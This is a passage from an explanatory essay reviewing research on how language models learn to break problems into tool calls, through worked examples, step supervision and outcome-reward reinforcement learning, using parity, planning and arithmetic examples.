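However, inverting a hash is hard only if the input is unpredictable. If the shop published the SHA-256 hash of a customer's twelve-digit order number, there would be only 10^12 candidates, and a machine that computes a billion hashes per second would find the number in at most 17 minutes. Common passwords can be found without such a search, because people have published tables of the hashes of these passwords.

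### Planners, constraint solvers and search engines

So far the model has had to choose the procedure, even if only by calling the right solver. Some tools find the procedure for it. An automated planner takes a formal description of a situation, a goal and the allowed actions, and decomposes the task into steps by searching for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, combined a planner with GPT-4. The model translated each problem from English into PDDL, a planning language, the planner searched for a plan, and the model translated the plan back into English. They used 20 problems from each of seven areas, such as rearranging stacks of blocks or mixing cocktails with a robot bartender. Given one worked example, GPT-4 alone produced a correct plan for 30% of the block problems and none of the cocktail problems. With the planner, it solved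 90% and 100%.

The model's contribution was small but essential. Without a worked example of a PDDL file, the combined system solved no problems in any of the seven areas. In one such attempt, GPT-4 invented a term that was not in the planner's rules and left out that one of the blocks was on the table. Even with an example, the system solved none of the problems about painting floor tiles, because GPT-4 left out connections between tiles, which made the problems unsolvable. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to similar errors.

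People also did part of the identification in this experiment. They wrote the file that defines the possible actions in each area, supplied the worked example, and decided that the planner was the right tool. GPT-4 is old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but any model that uses a planner still needs a correct formal description of the problem. The planner also has limits. Within 200 seconds, it found a provably shortest plan for only 20% of the cocktail problems, although a faster search that accepts longer plans solved them all.

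Liu and colleagues expect the approach to work for any type of problem that has a sound and complete solver, meaning one that returns only correct solutions and finds one whenever one exists. Constraint solvers, for example, look for values that satisfy every condition in a list. Given clean labelled strings, a model could write one condition per string, requiring the XOR of the bits in the secret positions to equal the label. It would only have to state what counts as a solution, so it would not need to know Gaussian elimination.

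A solver doesn't help with a subset that exists only in the training labels, because the model has no conditions to write down. For noisy parity or hash inversion, the conditions are easy to write, but no known solver is fast enough to be useful on large instances.

A search engine can supply a decomposition that somebody has already written down. A model that has never encountered elimination could search for a way to recover a hidden subset from XOR labels, find a description of the method, and turn it into code. It has to recognise the problem well enough to write a good query. If it searched for a way to predict binary labels from 100 features, it would probably find advice on training classifiers, which is how AIDE-ML went wrong. It also has to follow the method correctly. A search engine can return the secret subset itself only if someone has published it or enough labelled strings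 to work it out.

The table summarises what each tool leaves for the model to learn.

| Case | What the tool does | What the model must learn | Does the hardness survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, subset stated in the prompt | XORs the bits | To copy the right bits into the calls | No |
| Parity, subset only in the training labels | XORs the bits it receives | The subset itself | Yes, all of it |
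| Parity, clean labelled strings within reach | Finds the subset by elimination | To recognise a parity problem and call a solver | No |
| Unfamiliar rule, labelled strings within reach | Tests proposed programs | To propose the right rule | Yes, unless pretraining makes the rule a likely guess |
| Noisy parity with hundreds of relevant bits | Runs algorithms that take too long | A faster method than any known | Yes, for the tool as well, by conjecture |
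| Computing a hash | Returns the hash | To write the call | No |
| Inverting a hash of an unpredictable input | Tries inputs without finishing | A faster method than any known | Yes, for the tool as well, by conjecture |
| Planning or constraint problem | Finds the steps or values | To write a correct formal description | Only in the description, if the solver finishes in time |
| Problem with a published method | Returns the method | To write a good query and follow the method | Only in the query and in applying the method |

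## Learning to decompose from worked examples

A model with a tool mostly has to learn decomposition, meaning which steps to take, in what order and on which inputs. Searching for a decomposition can take thousands of years, as in the example of ten calls chosen from fifty tools, but a model only has to search if nobody shows it the steps. If the same ten calls solve every problem, a learner can copy them from a single transcript of a correct run.

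This is the strongest reason to think that the remaining burden is light. The theory behind it covers even parity.

### A tree of partial parities

Wies and colleagues consider strings of d bits with a secret subset of d/2 positions. Suppose d is 8 and the secret positions are 1, 3, 4 and 7. If the training data has only final answers, it might contain the string 10010010 and the label 1, because an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. With step supervision, it also contains the parity of bits 1 and 3, which is 1, and the parity of bits 4 and 7, which is 0. The XOR of these two parities is the final answer.

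For longer strings, the pairing continues. With 16 secret positions out of 32, the first round gives eight parities, one for each pair of positions. Pairing those results gives four more parities, then two, then one, so each string comes with 15 labels. The labels form a tree with the parities of the original pairs at the bottom and the full parity at the top.

The network reads the string and the labels so far, and learns to predict the next label. During training it always receives the correct earlier labels, but afterwards it relies on its own predictions, so one mistake can cause errors in all the labels above it in the tree. However, the final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 15 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the answer fails at most 1.5% of the time.

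Each label depends on only two earlier tokens, no matter how long the string is. If s is the sum of two bits, the formula 2s² − 4s + 1 equals 1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ. Wies and colleagues build on an existing theorem about recurrent networks, in which the amount of training depends on a complexity measure. This measure grows polynomially with the length of the sequence, but exponentially with the number of inputs behind each label and with the degree of the polynomial that relates those inputs to the label. Both stay at two here, so the number of SGD steps needed to reach an error rate of ε on strings of length d grows roughly as (d/ε)², and doubling the length about quadruples the training.

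Without the intermediate labels, the answer depends on d/2 bits at once, and the same measure grows exponentially with d. That growth alone doesn't prove that training fails, so Wies and colleagues rely on a 2017 result by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which shows that for almost every secret subset, the error rate stays close to 50% unless the number of gradient updates is exponential in d. As before, this result applies to exact gradients and not to every form of SGD.

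Counting the candidates makes the gap more intuitive. There are 601,080,390 ways to choose 16 positions out of 32, and every wrong choice scores 50%, however close it is to the right one. But there are only 496 pairs of positions. The right pair always matches its label, while any other pair matches it half the time, so even a learner that receives only averages can find the right pair. Step supervision replaces one search through 600 million subsets with eight searches through 496 pairs, followed by a few easy steps higher up the tree.

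Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on this task. At 32 bits, the network learned easily with the intermediate labels but made no progress without them in over two million training steps. They counted accuracy above 60% as success. This threshold is less lenient than it sounds, because accuracy typically jumped above 95% soon after it left chance level.

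### Every polynomial-time function, at a price

The same method works for any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, not only parity. Every such function has a polynomial-size circuit of logic gates with a few inputs each. If the training data lists the output of every gate, with each gate after the gates that feed it, every label again depends on only a few earlier tokens, so a network can learn the function with a polynomial amount of training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time learner, gradient-based or not, to learn from inputs and final answers alone.

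The drawback of step supervision is the number of labels it requires. A circuit that factors the shop's order numbers by trial division would need thousands of gates for each of up to a million divisions, so a single training example would contain billions of labels. For a model with Python, a worked example consists of a few lines of code, the returned count and a reply in the right language. Step supervision needs far fewer labels with tools, because someone only has to demonstrate the calls, not what happens inside them.

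Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few labels per example would do. For parity, they need a number of labels proportional to d.

### Trained on 5 digits, correct at 1,000

Their theorem also covers only one input length at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on 32-bit strings can handle 64-bit strings. Malach and colleagues study this problem in *To Infinity and Beyond* for models with fixed memory, such as Mamba, a state space model that compresses everything it has read into a state of constant size. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, instead keep the earlier text available, using memory that grows with the text's length.

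A single tool call is not enough for a model with fixed memory. Suppose the memory holds 100 bits, so the model can be in about 10^30 states, and it asks a calculator to add two 40-digit numbers. The model has to read the whole reply before it starts to write its answer, and from then on the answer depends only on its state. It can therefore give at most about 10^30 different answers, but there are about 10^40 possible sums, so it must get nearly all of them wrong. A chain of thought doesn't help, because the thoughts pass through the same memory. Real models have much larger memories, but for any fixed size, they fail once the answers are long enough.

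If the model can call a memory tool without limit, it can leave the numbers in the tool and fetch digits as needed. For column addition, it then only has to track two digits and a carry at a time, which have just 200 possible combinations. A modest number of five-digit sums can show all of them.

Malach and colleagues prove a general version of this for any computable task. The training transcripts come from a Turing machine that already solves the task. The model tracks the machine's internal state in its thoughts and uses tool calls to read, write and move along the tape. Once the transcripts cover enough combinations of state and symbol, the error stays low for problems of any length. The learner in the proof only matches strings against its training data. Malach and colleagues believe gradient descent would give similar results, but they don't prove it.

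The experiments did use gradient training. The models could create pointers into the text, move them one token at a time and read the token at a pointer. The transcripts imitated the usual written methods, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole calculation matched. In the logic task, the model evaluated a network of AND and OR operations and used a search tool instead of pointers.

| Task | Largest in training | Mamba | Pythia, a transformer |
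|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | Did not extrapolate |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 79% at 20 digits |
| Logic network | 10 nodes | 98% at 1,000 nodes | 5% at 1,000 nodes |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 49% at 12 disks | 100% at 8 disks, under 5% beyond |

Copying a decomposition worked very well for addition. With multiple tool calls, the model extended a method it had seen on short problems to numbers 200 times as long. When Malach and colleagues removed the tool or allowed only one call, the model generalized little or not at all to longer numbers.

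The result is weaker for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle also used to test large language models. The player moves a stack of disks between three rods, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The model solved 49% of the larger puzzles in the best of ten training runs with different starting weights, so a typical run did worse. But the shortest solution grows from 255 moves for 8 disks to 4,095 for 12. If errors were independent, solving 49% of the larger puzzles would require about 99.98% accuracy per move. The model had learned the procedure quite well, but tiny error rates add up over thousands of moves.

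The transformers' results show that a model can copy a decomposition perfectly at the lengths it has seen and still fail on longer ones. This matters less if the tool is a code interpreter. The same loop can add 5-digit or 1,000-digit numbers column by column, so the model doesn't have to repeat the step itself.

### How many examples the steps save

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) is a theoretical study of how many examples a learner needs with and without visible steps. A fixed rule adds one token at a time, and the token it adds at step T is the answer. If the learner sees only answers, the number of examples it needs can stay constant as T grows, increase linearly with T, or increase at almost any rate in between. If it sees the whole chain, the number doesn't depend on T.

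A simplified version of one of their constructions shows why. An endless tape of bits is hidden from the learner, and the rule takes the first k bits and returns the next one. With T = 100, a learner that starts from the first k bits and sees only the final answer learns only bit k + 100, so it needs 100 examples to learn bits 101 to 200. One visible chain that starts from the first 100 bits contains all of them.

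The result requires the rules for a single step to be learnable, meaning that they have finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class of rules can produce. Hanneke and colleagues construct a class that violates this condition and is trivial to learn when T is even but impossible to learn when T is odd, even when the steps are visible.

How much a learner gains also depends on what the steps reveal. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by how often a wrong rule would produce both the same steps and the same answer as the right one. Suppose that every seriously wrong rule gives the right answer on 99% of inputs, but arrives there by the right steps on only 50%. An answer alone then exposes a wrong rule 1% of the time, while an answer with its steps does so half the time. For a million candidate rules and 95% confidence,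 their bound on the number of examples with steps is

(ln 1,000,000 + ln 20) / (−ln 0.5) = 16.8 / 0.69 ≈ 25.

With answers only, the corresponding number is about 1,700.

Altabaa and colleagues tested this on finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol and move between a few states. Showing the states as well as the final verdict gave a roughly 600-fold gain for ten-symbol strings, and most of that came from the early states. In another family of rules, where each new bit depends on a weighted sum of the previous eight, the theory predicted a sixfold gain and the experiment gave about fivefold. Steps unrelated to the answer bring no gain. They can even do harm if the model can produce the right answers but not the demonstrated steps, because training then pushes it to match those steps anyway.

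These results count examples and ignore computation, since the learners can compare all candidate rules. For parity, this leaves out the main benefit of the steps, which is that they spare the learner the search for the right subset. The steps can't save many examples, because forty labelled strings are enough to determine a 20-bit subset without them. The exponential gap that Wies and colleagues found is therefore better evidence about gradient training than a factor of 5 or 600 in the number of examples.

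Splitting a problem into steps can reduce error, but too many steps can raise it again. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat each step as a choice among m options and argue that its error rate grows as m^(2/k), where k is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. If k = 4 and a question has 10,000 possible answers, choosing among them directly gives a relative error of 100. Four successive choices among ten options cover the same number of answers with a total error of about 13. Fourteen two-way choices give about 20, because there are more chances to go wrong. The exact numbers rest on upper bounds and assume that each step has equally good training data, but they suggest that developers should demonstrate a few substantial tool calls rather than a long series of trivial ones.

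### Copying the decomposer or the solver

All of this theory concerns small, clean problems. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tried something similar with language models. It split question answering between a decomposer, which writes up to three sub-questions, and a solver, which answers them. For example, if the question is how many field goals two teams kicked in the first half of a match, the decomposer writes a separate sub-question for each team. The paper tested which role a small model could more easily learn from a large one, a process known as distillation.

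The large model was GPT-3.5 and the small one was Vicuna-13B, both long outdated. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For DROP, a set of questions about short passages, it gives a score out of 100 for how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
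| Vicuna, no extra training | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Vicuna, trained on GPT-3.5's sub-questions | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, no extra training | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 49.0 | 13.4 |

The trained decomposer was about as good as GPT-3.5, while the trained solver was far worse. Wu and colleagues explain this by saying that solving takes a lot of knowledge, which is hard to compress into a small model, while decomposing is more abstract. If that is right, it favors a model with tools, which has to decompose problems but can leave much of the solving to the tools.

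The mathematics results are weaker support than they look, though, because Vicuna without extra training was already only 2.2 points behind GPT-3.5 as a decomposer, which left little to distil. DROP is more informative, since training closed almost all of an 8.6-point gap. Part of the trained solvers' failure also seems to be an artefact, because they sometimes answered a sub-question instead of the main question.

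Wu and colleagues also report that decomposition transfers between subjects. A decomposer trained on mathematics scored 51.1 on DROP, and one trained on DROP scored 63.2 on mathematics, whereas solvers transferred the same way scored 8.0 and 11.3. However, the decomposers' gain over untrained Vicuna was only about 4 points on DROP and practically zero in mathematics. The clear finding is that solvers got worse in a new subject, while decomposers did not.

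Neither of these tasks involved tools. In 2025, Malach and colleagues studied a task in which a model uses tools to repair a program spread over several files. They told a coding model with 32 billion weights what the bug was and how to fix it, and had it attempt the task many times by running commands and editing files. They trained models with 1.4 billion weights, including a transformer and Mamba, on around 100,000 of its transcripts. The transformer repaired over 90% of the smaller programs, and Mamba held up better on programs larger than any in training. So small models can copy a multi-step policy for calling tools from a large one, though Malach and colleagues didn't compare this with copying the solver.

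### Where the worked examples come from

One objection to worked examples is that someone must already know the decomposition. To label a string with the parity of bits 1 and 3, the developers must know that both positions are in the secret subset, so the labels reveal the subset piece by piece. Malach and colleagues generated their arithmetic transcripts with a program that implemented the method. Wu and colleagues list a capable teacher among their assumptions.

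The usual reply is that human writing contains a vast number of decompositions. Textbooks work through long addition and Gaussian elimination, open-source programs spell out procedures line by line, and documentation describes what a tool does and which inputs it takes, and often shows a typical call. A model trained on such text can learn from examples written by millions of people, even though they weren't writing to teach a model.

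Wu and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why Vicuna didn't already have the skill. They guess that decomposition is "easy to distill but difficult to acquire", and that large models acquire it from huge amounts of text in pretraining. They compare this to physics, where discovering a law is much harder than learning it in class. This guess is plausible, but they did not test it.

The earlier results on parity and planning give some indirect support. GPT-5-Thinking's training data probably included material on parity. GPT-4 needed a worked example before it could write usable planning files, but one example closed most of the gap.

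The reply is more than sufficient for the shop, because programs that factor numbers are common online, and so are examples of choosing between two outputs according to whether a count is odd. More generally, the difficulty of a decomposition doesn't prevent a model from learning it when the model's training data includes the published method.

The reply does not extend to hidden parameters, such as a newly chosen secret subset, because no public text contains them. It is also less convincing where writers leave out steps. Hanneke and colleagues contrast a student who sees only a master's polished proofs with one who also sees the false starts, and most published mathematics shows only the polished proofs. The guarantee from Wies and colleagues requires a label for every node of the tree, so it doesn't cover solutions that skip steps. Altabaa and colleagues' results on automata suggest that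 an incomplete record can still help a lot, but this evidence comes from very simple machines.

For some tasks, every step is well documented, but nobody has written up the whole task. A job might need a database query, a unit conversion and a scheduling program in an order that appears in no manual. Existing text still makes each step easier to guess, but the model has to combine the steps itself.

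Developers can produce some of the missing examples by running a capable model and keeping only its successful attempts. Wu and colleagues did this by discarding sub-questions that had led GPT-3.5 to a wrong answer. Training on the rest raised Vicuna's score as a decomposer on DROP from 55.2 to 58.0, slightly above GPT-3.5's. A student can therefore do better than its teacher if something checks the teacher's results. But the teacher has to succeed at least occasionally. If nobody has decomposed a problem and no available model ever solves it, a model would have to find the steps without examples to copy.

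## Learning to decompose from final-answer rewards

Developers can train a model with an outcome reward even if they don't know the steps, because they only need a set of problems and a verifier for the final answers.

The drawback of a final-answer reward is that it applies to every tool call in an attempt, including the useless ones. Training can separate essential calls from useless ones only over many attempts, and only if the essential calls appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

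### The task-advantage ratio

Barzilai and colleagues turn this comparison into a theorem. They assume a language model has a fixed set of ready-made operations, which they call tasks. At each step the model picks one task, which adds the next token. Training changes only how likely the model is to pick each task at each step. These assumptions suit a model with tools quite well, since a calculator also works from the start and the model only has to learn when to call it.

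During training, the model attempts a problem again and again until the verifier accepts an answer, and the update makes the choices in the accepted attempt more likely. For a given step and operation, the task-advantage ratio is

ρ = P(success if the model picks the operation) / P(success if it picks anything else),

where the model makes all its other choices as it currently does. For example, if its answers are right 60% of the time when it calls a unit converter at step 3, and 40% of the time when it does something else there, the ratio is 1.5.

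The theorem gives the average effect of one update on the operation's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Apart from constants such as the learning rate, the change is

P(picked | success) × (1 − P(picked)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The first two factors are never negative, so training makes an operation more likely if its ratio ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. If the model calls the unit converter half the time, the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.1, which is positive, so the call becomes more likely. The formula doesn't include whether the operation is correct, so training also reinforces a wrong operation if it happens to raise the success rate.

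Now suppose that at every step the right operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some positive margin α, that every wrong operation has a ratio below 1, and that this stays true as the model improves. Then, with high probability, training brings the success rate to at least 1 − ε after a number of updates proportional to

(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) / m².

Here S is the number of steps, and m is the smaller of ε and the base model's lowest probability of picking the right operation at any step. Doubling S roughly quadruples the amount of training needed.

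The model simplifies real training in several ways. The probability of picking an operation depends on the step number but not on the problem, and learning what to do at one step doesn't affect the choices at another. The operations also never change. Barzilai and colleagues justify this with evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities acquired in pretraining, but other researchers dispute that claim.

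### Parity and a more forgiving problem

The margin α can vary widely between problems of the same length. In parity with an XOR tool, the model reads 20 bits from left to right and decides whether to include each one in the running parity. Suppose the base model makes each decision by a coin flip.

If the model decides correctly about position 7, its other 19 decisions are also all correct with probability 2^−19, and its answer is then always right. If any of those 19 is wrong, it has the wrong subset and its answer is right half the time. If it decides wrongly about position 7, its answer is right half the time whatever else it decides. The correct decision therefore raises the success rate from 50% to about 50.0001%, and α is 2^−19.

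For comparison, take a problem that also has 20 steps with two options each, but in which every wrong step halves the chance of success. A right choice then doubles the success rate, whatever the model does at the other steps, so α is 1. If some wrong steps cut the chance by more than half, α is still at least 1, so the factor 1 + 1/α is at most 2.

| | Parity on 20 bits | Each wrong step halves success |
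|---|---|---|
| Success rate if a given step is right | 50.0001% | 0.42% |
| Success rate if that step is wrong | 50% | 0.21% |
| Task-advantage ratio | 1.0000019 | 2 |
| α | 1/524,288 | 1 |
| Factor 1 + 1/α | about 524,000 | 2 |
| Average first update, apart from constants | 0.0000005 | 0.17 |

The parity learner gets far more rewards, but they carry almost no information about which decisions to keep. The rewards in the other problem are rare but informative. Barzilai and colleagues prove more generally that if each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by λ, then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ, however many steps there are. Even if a wrong step reduces the chance of success by only 10%, the factor is just 10.

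The convergence bound is an upper limit, so a large factor does not by itself prove that learning is slow. But the tiny updates for parity and the earlier theorems about gradient training suggest that it is. Barzilai and colleagues also plot the number of updates needed for 90% accuracy, which grows exponentially with length for parity and roughly as the square of the length when the advantage is constant.

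They think that exponential cases like parity are unlikely to arise in practice when language models solve reasoning problems, because wrong steps usually make a right answer less likely and a model can often recover from a few of them. This is plausible for school mathematics, where a mistake in one line tends to make the final answer wrong. They haven't proved it, though, and they name measuring the ratio in real language models as an open problem. The argument also doesn't cover hidden parameters such as a newly chosen secret subset, where a nearly correct guess is no more useful than a random one.

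### Few updates can still take many attempts

The bound counts updates, but each update requires a batch of successful attempts. According to the proof, the batch should grow as S² × (1 + 1/α)², because the learner has to measure each advantage accurately enough to act on it. Across all updates, the number of successful attempts therefore grows with the cube of 1 + 1/α, which is 8 for the forgiving problem and about 10^17 for parity. A program that checked all 1,048,576 subsets against forty labelled strings would finish long before the learner did.

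The bound also leaves out failed attempts, because the model tries again until it succeeds. In the forgiving problem with 20 steps, a base model that picks the right option half the time succeeds with probability 0.75^20, about once in 315 attempts. With 100 steps, it would succeed about once in 3 × 10^12 attempts. The number of attempts needed for the first update therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the number of updates grows only as its square.

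Counting only updates can be very misleading, as the example of ten calls chosen from fifty tools shows. If just one sequence works, success is impossible after a wrong call, so the right call has an infinite task-advantage ratio and the factor is 1, the best possible value. But a model that picks tools at random succeeds only once in 10^17 attempts. If each wrong call only halved the chance of success, the same model would succeed with probability 0.51^10, or about once in 840 attempts, and could start learning almost immediately.

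The base model has to succeed often enough to receive rewards, and correct steps have to lead to more rewards. Researchers call the first requirement coverage, meaning that the base model gives good outputs enough probability for training to find them. Barzilai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, which showed that in many cases reinforcement learning cannot succeed without good coverage.

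Coverage depends heavily on small differences in the base model. If a problem requires one particular sequence of 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time produces that sequence in 12% of attempts. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and at 10%, once in 10^20. A claim that outcome rewards cannot teach a certain decomposition therefore applies only to a particular base model and may be false for a better one.

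With enough coverage, the lack of feedback on individual steps may matter less. Barzilai and colleagues cite a result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) that in some settings, learning from outcomes is harder than learning with intermediate supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the sequence length.

### Training that settles on a half-right solution

A poor base model can also send training in the wrong direction when rewards are frequent. Barzilai and colleagues prove this for a problem with only two steps, where the model writes a 1 or a 2 at each step. The same structure can arise with tools.

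Suppose the shop's model has to quote prices. It calls a catalogue to get the product's code, then calls a price list to get the price for that code. The catalogue and the price list each have a current and an old version. Using both current versions always gives the right price. Using both old versions gives the right price for the half of the products whose prices have not changed. Mixing versions always fails because the codes don't match.

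Let p be the probability that the model picks the current version in each call. Picking the current version in one call leads to success if the other call is also current, which has probability p. Picking the old version leads to success with probability (1 − p)/2. The task-advantage ratio of the current version is therefore

ρ = 2p / (1 − p),

which is above 1 only if p is above 1/3. At p = 0.4, the current version succeeds 40% of the time and the old one 30%, so training favours the current version and ends with a success rate of 100%. At p = 0.3, the figures are 30% and 35%. Training then favours the old version, which makes a current pick even less likely to find a match, and the model ends up using two old versions and quoting the right price half the time.

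The developers would see the success rate rise steadily from 33.5% to 50% and then stop. The proof assumes infinitely large batches, but simulations with batches of 256 gave the same outcome.

There are only four possible sequences, so the size of the search doesn't explain this failure. A few worked examples that moved p from 0.3 to 0.4 would be enough to prevent it. The failure is therefore good evidence that training on outcome rewards can miss a simple decomposition, but a poor basis for predicting that a model will never learn it.

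### Going back after a wrong step

In the cases discussed so far, a single wrong step ruins an attempt or at least makes it less likely to succeed. A model that notices its mistakes and backtracks needs far fewer attempts. In *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025) propose a training method based on this idea, called the Diligent Learner.

They illustrate the kind of search they mean with a proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². A textbook would print only the attempt that works, but one might first compare the sizes of the three numbers, which gives no contradiction in one of the cases. One might then go back to the start and look at remainders after division by 2. The right side is even, but a and b could both be odd, so there is no contradiction here either. Going back one step and dividing by 3 instead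 works. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1, so a² + b² is a multiple of 3 only if a and b both are, and then they have a common factor.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write γ for the step-success probability, the chance that the model proposes a correct next step from a correct partial solution. A step is correct if some complete solution can still follow from it, so there may be many correct steps. With γ = 0.1 and 20 steps, an attempt without backtracking succeeds once in 10^20 times. If the model can return to the last correct step after each failure, it needs ten proposals per step on average, or 200 in total. It may also follow a wrong proposal for a while before it notices. If each of the 180 failures wastes up to 100 steps, that adds at most 18,000 steps, which is still tiny compared with 10^20.

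Their theorem requires that the model can learn, from a feasible number of worked solutions, to propose correct steps with probability at least some fixed γ at every point. The model must also be able to learn to recognise a dead end once it has gone far enough into it, and to return to the last correct step. The learner also has access to a validator that can judge whether a chain of steps and its answer are correct, so the method uses more than an outcome reward, although it doesn't need records of failed attempts.

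The search is short because γ is required to stay above a fixed value. If γ started at 1 and halved with each step, the twentieth step alone would take about 524,000 proposals, and the thirtieth about 537 million.

The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that a model can reach such a γ. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider this very likely for natural data, since a model only has to find one of many acceptable continuations some of the time. Earlier theory made the much stronger assumption that there is a single correct next token. Later experiments have tested whether γ stays high in language models as problems get longer.

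Their parity example shows how much the validator can contribute. Each input has 40 bits, and the first step of each worked solution is the parity of 20 secret positions. Each later step combines the result with one of those same bits, which cancels it, until only four of the 20 still affect the final answer. A model trained on these solutions in the ordinary way quickly learns all the later steps but gets the first right only about 50% of the time, so about half of its final answers are wrong. It also doesn't learn to compute the answer directly from the four remaining bits, because every worked solution starts with the correct parity, and following the later steps from there already predicts the answer perfectly.

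The Diligent Learner can guess the first bit and switch to the other value if the guess leads to a wrong answer. This gives γ = 1/2 for that step without any knowledge of the secret positions. Checking the final answer is enough to detect a wrong guess. The final answer depends on four of the 40 positions, which can be chosen in 91,390 ways, while the first step depends on 20, which can be chosen in about 1.4 × 10^11 ways, so learning to check is far easier than learning the first step.

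If the bits did not cancel, checking the answer would require computing the full 20-bit parity. A model given a new string could not tell which of its two guesses was right, so going back would not help. The method therefore works only if checking is easier than solving. That is often true in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or tests can check answers, but not for a secret subset that exists only in the training labels.

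### Easy instances

Another way to get informative rewards is to include easier problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can determine whether training succeeds.

In their problem, the input describes two separate chains of n points each, as a list of links in arbitrary order. The model is given a starting point and must name the last point of the same chain. It can write down intermediate points and stops when it reaches the end of either chain, so a model that moves at random has about a 50% chance of a reward. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this for every n without intermediate steps. Writing those steps reduces the task to following one link at a time.

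An instance is easy when the starting point is near the end of the chain. Suppose a poorly trained model follows the chain correctly 90% of the time at each step and otherwise jumps to a distant point. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that after such a jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. Starting three links from the end, it avoids jumping in 73% of attempts and is right in about 86%. Starting 100 links away, it avoids jumping in only 0.003% of attempts and is right in 50.001%. The reward is then almost independent of what the model does at any given step, as in parity.

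They prove that if a fixed share c of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end of the chain, the model follows the chain at each step with probability at least 1 − ε after a training time proportional to n²/(c × ε²). It can then solve problems from any starting point, including ones that never occurred in training. Reducing the share of these easy problems from 10% to 1% makes the bound on training time ten times as large. They also prove that if no problems start within, say, the last tenth of the chain, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

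Training leads the model to take the direct route along the right chain, even though the rewards do not favour short solutions and a model that moved back and forth along the chain before reaching the end would also score well.

These proofs concern a one-layer network without the usual non-linearity, which is much simpler than a language model. The network starts with a slight bias toward moving forward, and training updates only some of its weights, using exact average gradients. The positive theorem also requires the remaining problems to start far from the end, a condition that Ran-Milo and colleagues believe is only an artefact of the proof. In their experiments, the main results held without most of these restrictions.

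They also trained two language models on systems of equations, in which the model must solve a chain of variables to find the one the question asks for. The rewards depended on the final answer and its format. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems, which had a complexity of 15 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 20 for a model pretrained on simpler problems of the same kind.

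| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Model pretrained on simpler problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| All levels up to 10 (Qwen) or 17 (other model) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Both models did much better on the hardest problems when they trained on an easier mixture, even one that left out the hardest problems. A control experiment suggests that the mixture's greater variety was not the only reason. Training only on very simple problems also failed, so the mixture has to include problems that are hard enough. The experiment can't show exponential growth with only 15 or 20 levels, but the advantage is large and also appeared in a Llama model.

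For a model with fifty tools, the easy instances would be problems that need a single call, which a random pick solves once in fifty attempts. Once the model has learned these, two-call problems that add one new call to a known one are about as easy to learn. This works only if longer sequences build on shorter ones, as they do in the chain problem, where every step is the same operation.

Parity has easy instances too. If a string has a single 1, at position 7, its label is "odd" exactly when position 7 belongs to the secret subset, so only the decision about position 7 affects whether the answer is right. Twenty such strings, one for each position, are enough to identify the whole subset. The hardness theorems assume random data, where only about one 20-bit string in 52,000 has a single 1. A training set with many such strings would make the same function easy to learn.

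### Revealing part of the solution

If there are no easy problems but full solutions exist, developers can make hard problems easier by giving the model part of the solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called AdaBack, which shows the model the beginning of a known solution and rewards it for completing the rest correctly. If the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts at a problem, AdaBack reveals less of that solution next time, and otherwise it reveals more.

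If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, a full attempt succeeds with probability p^n. If all but the last step are revealed, it succeeds with probability p. Once the model has learned the last step, developers can hide the one before it, and so on. This replaces one large search with n small ones. The argument is idealised and not a theorem, so Amani and colleagues tested it on an artificial problem, the chain of parities.

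The model receives 16 bits and has to write 16 pairs of bits. It can choose the first bit of each pair freely. The second must be the XOR of that free bit, the input bit at the same position and the second bit of the previous pair (0 if there is none). For example, if the input begins 1, 0, 1 and the model chooses the free bits 0, 0, 1, the second bits must be 1, 1, 1. Random guessing gets all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts, and with even one mistake the model gets only the 0.1 reward for correct format.

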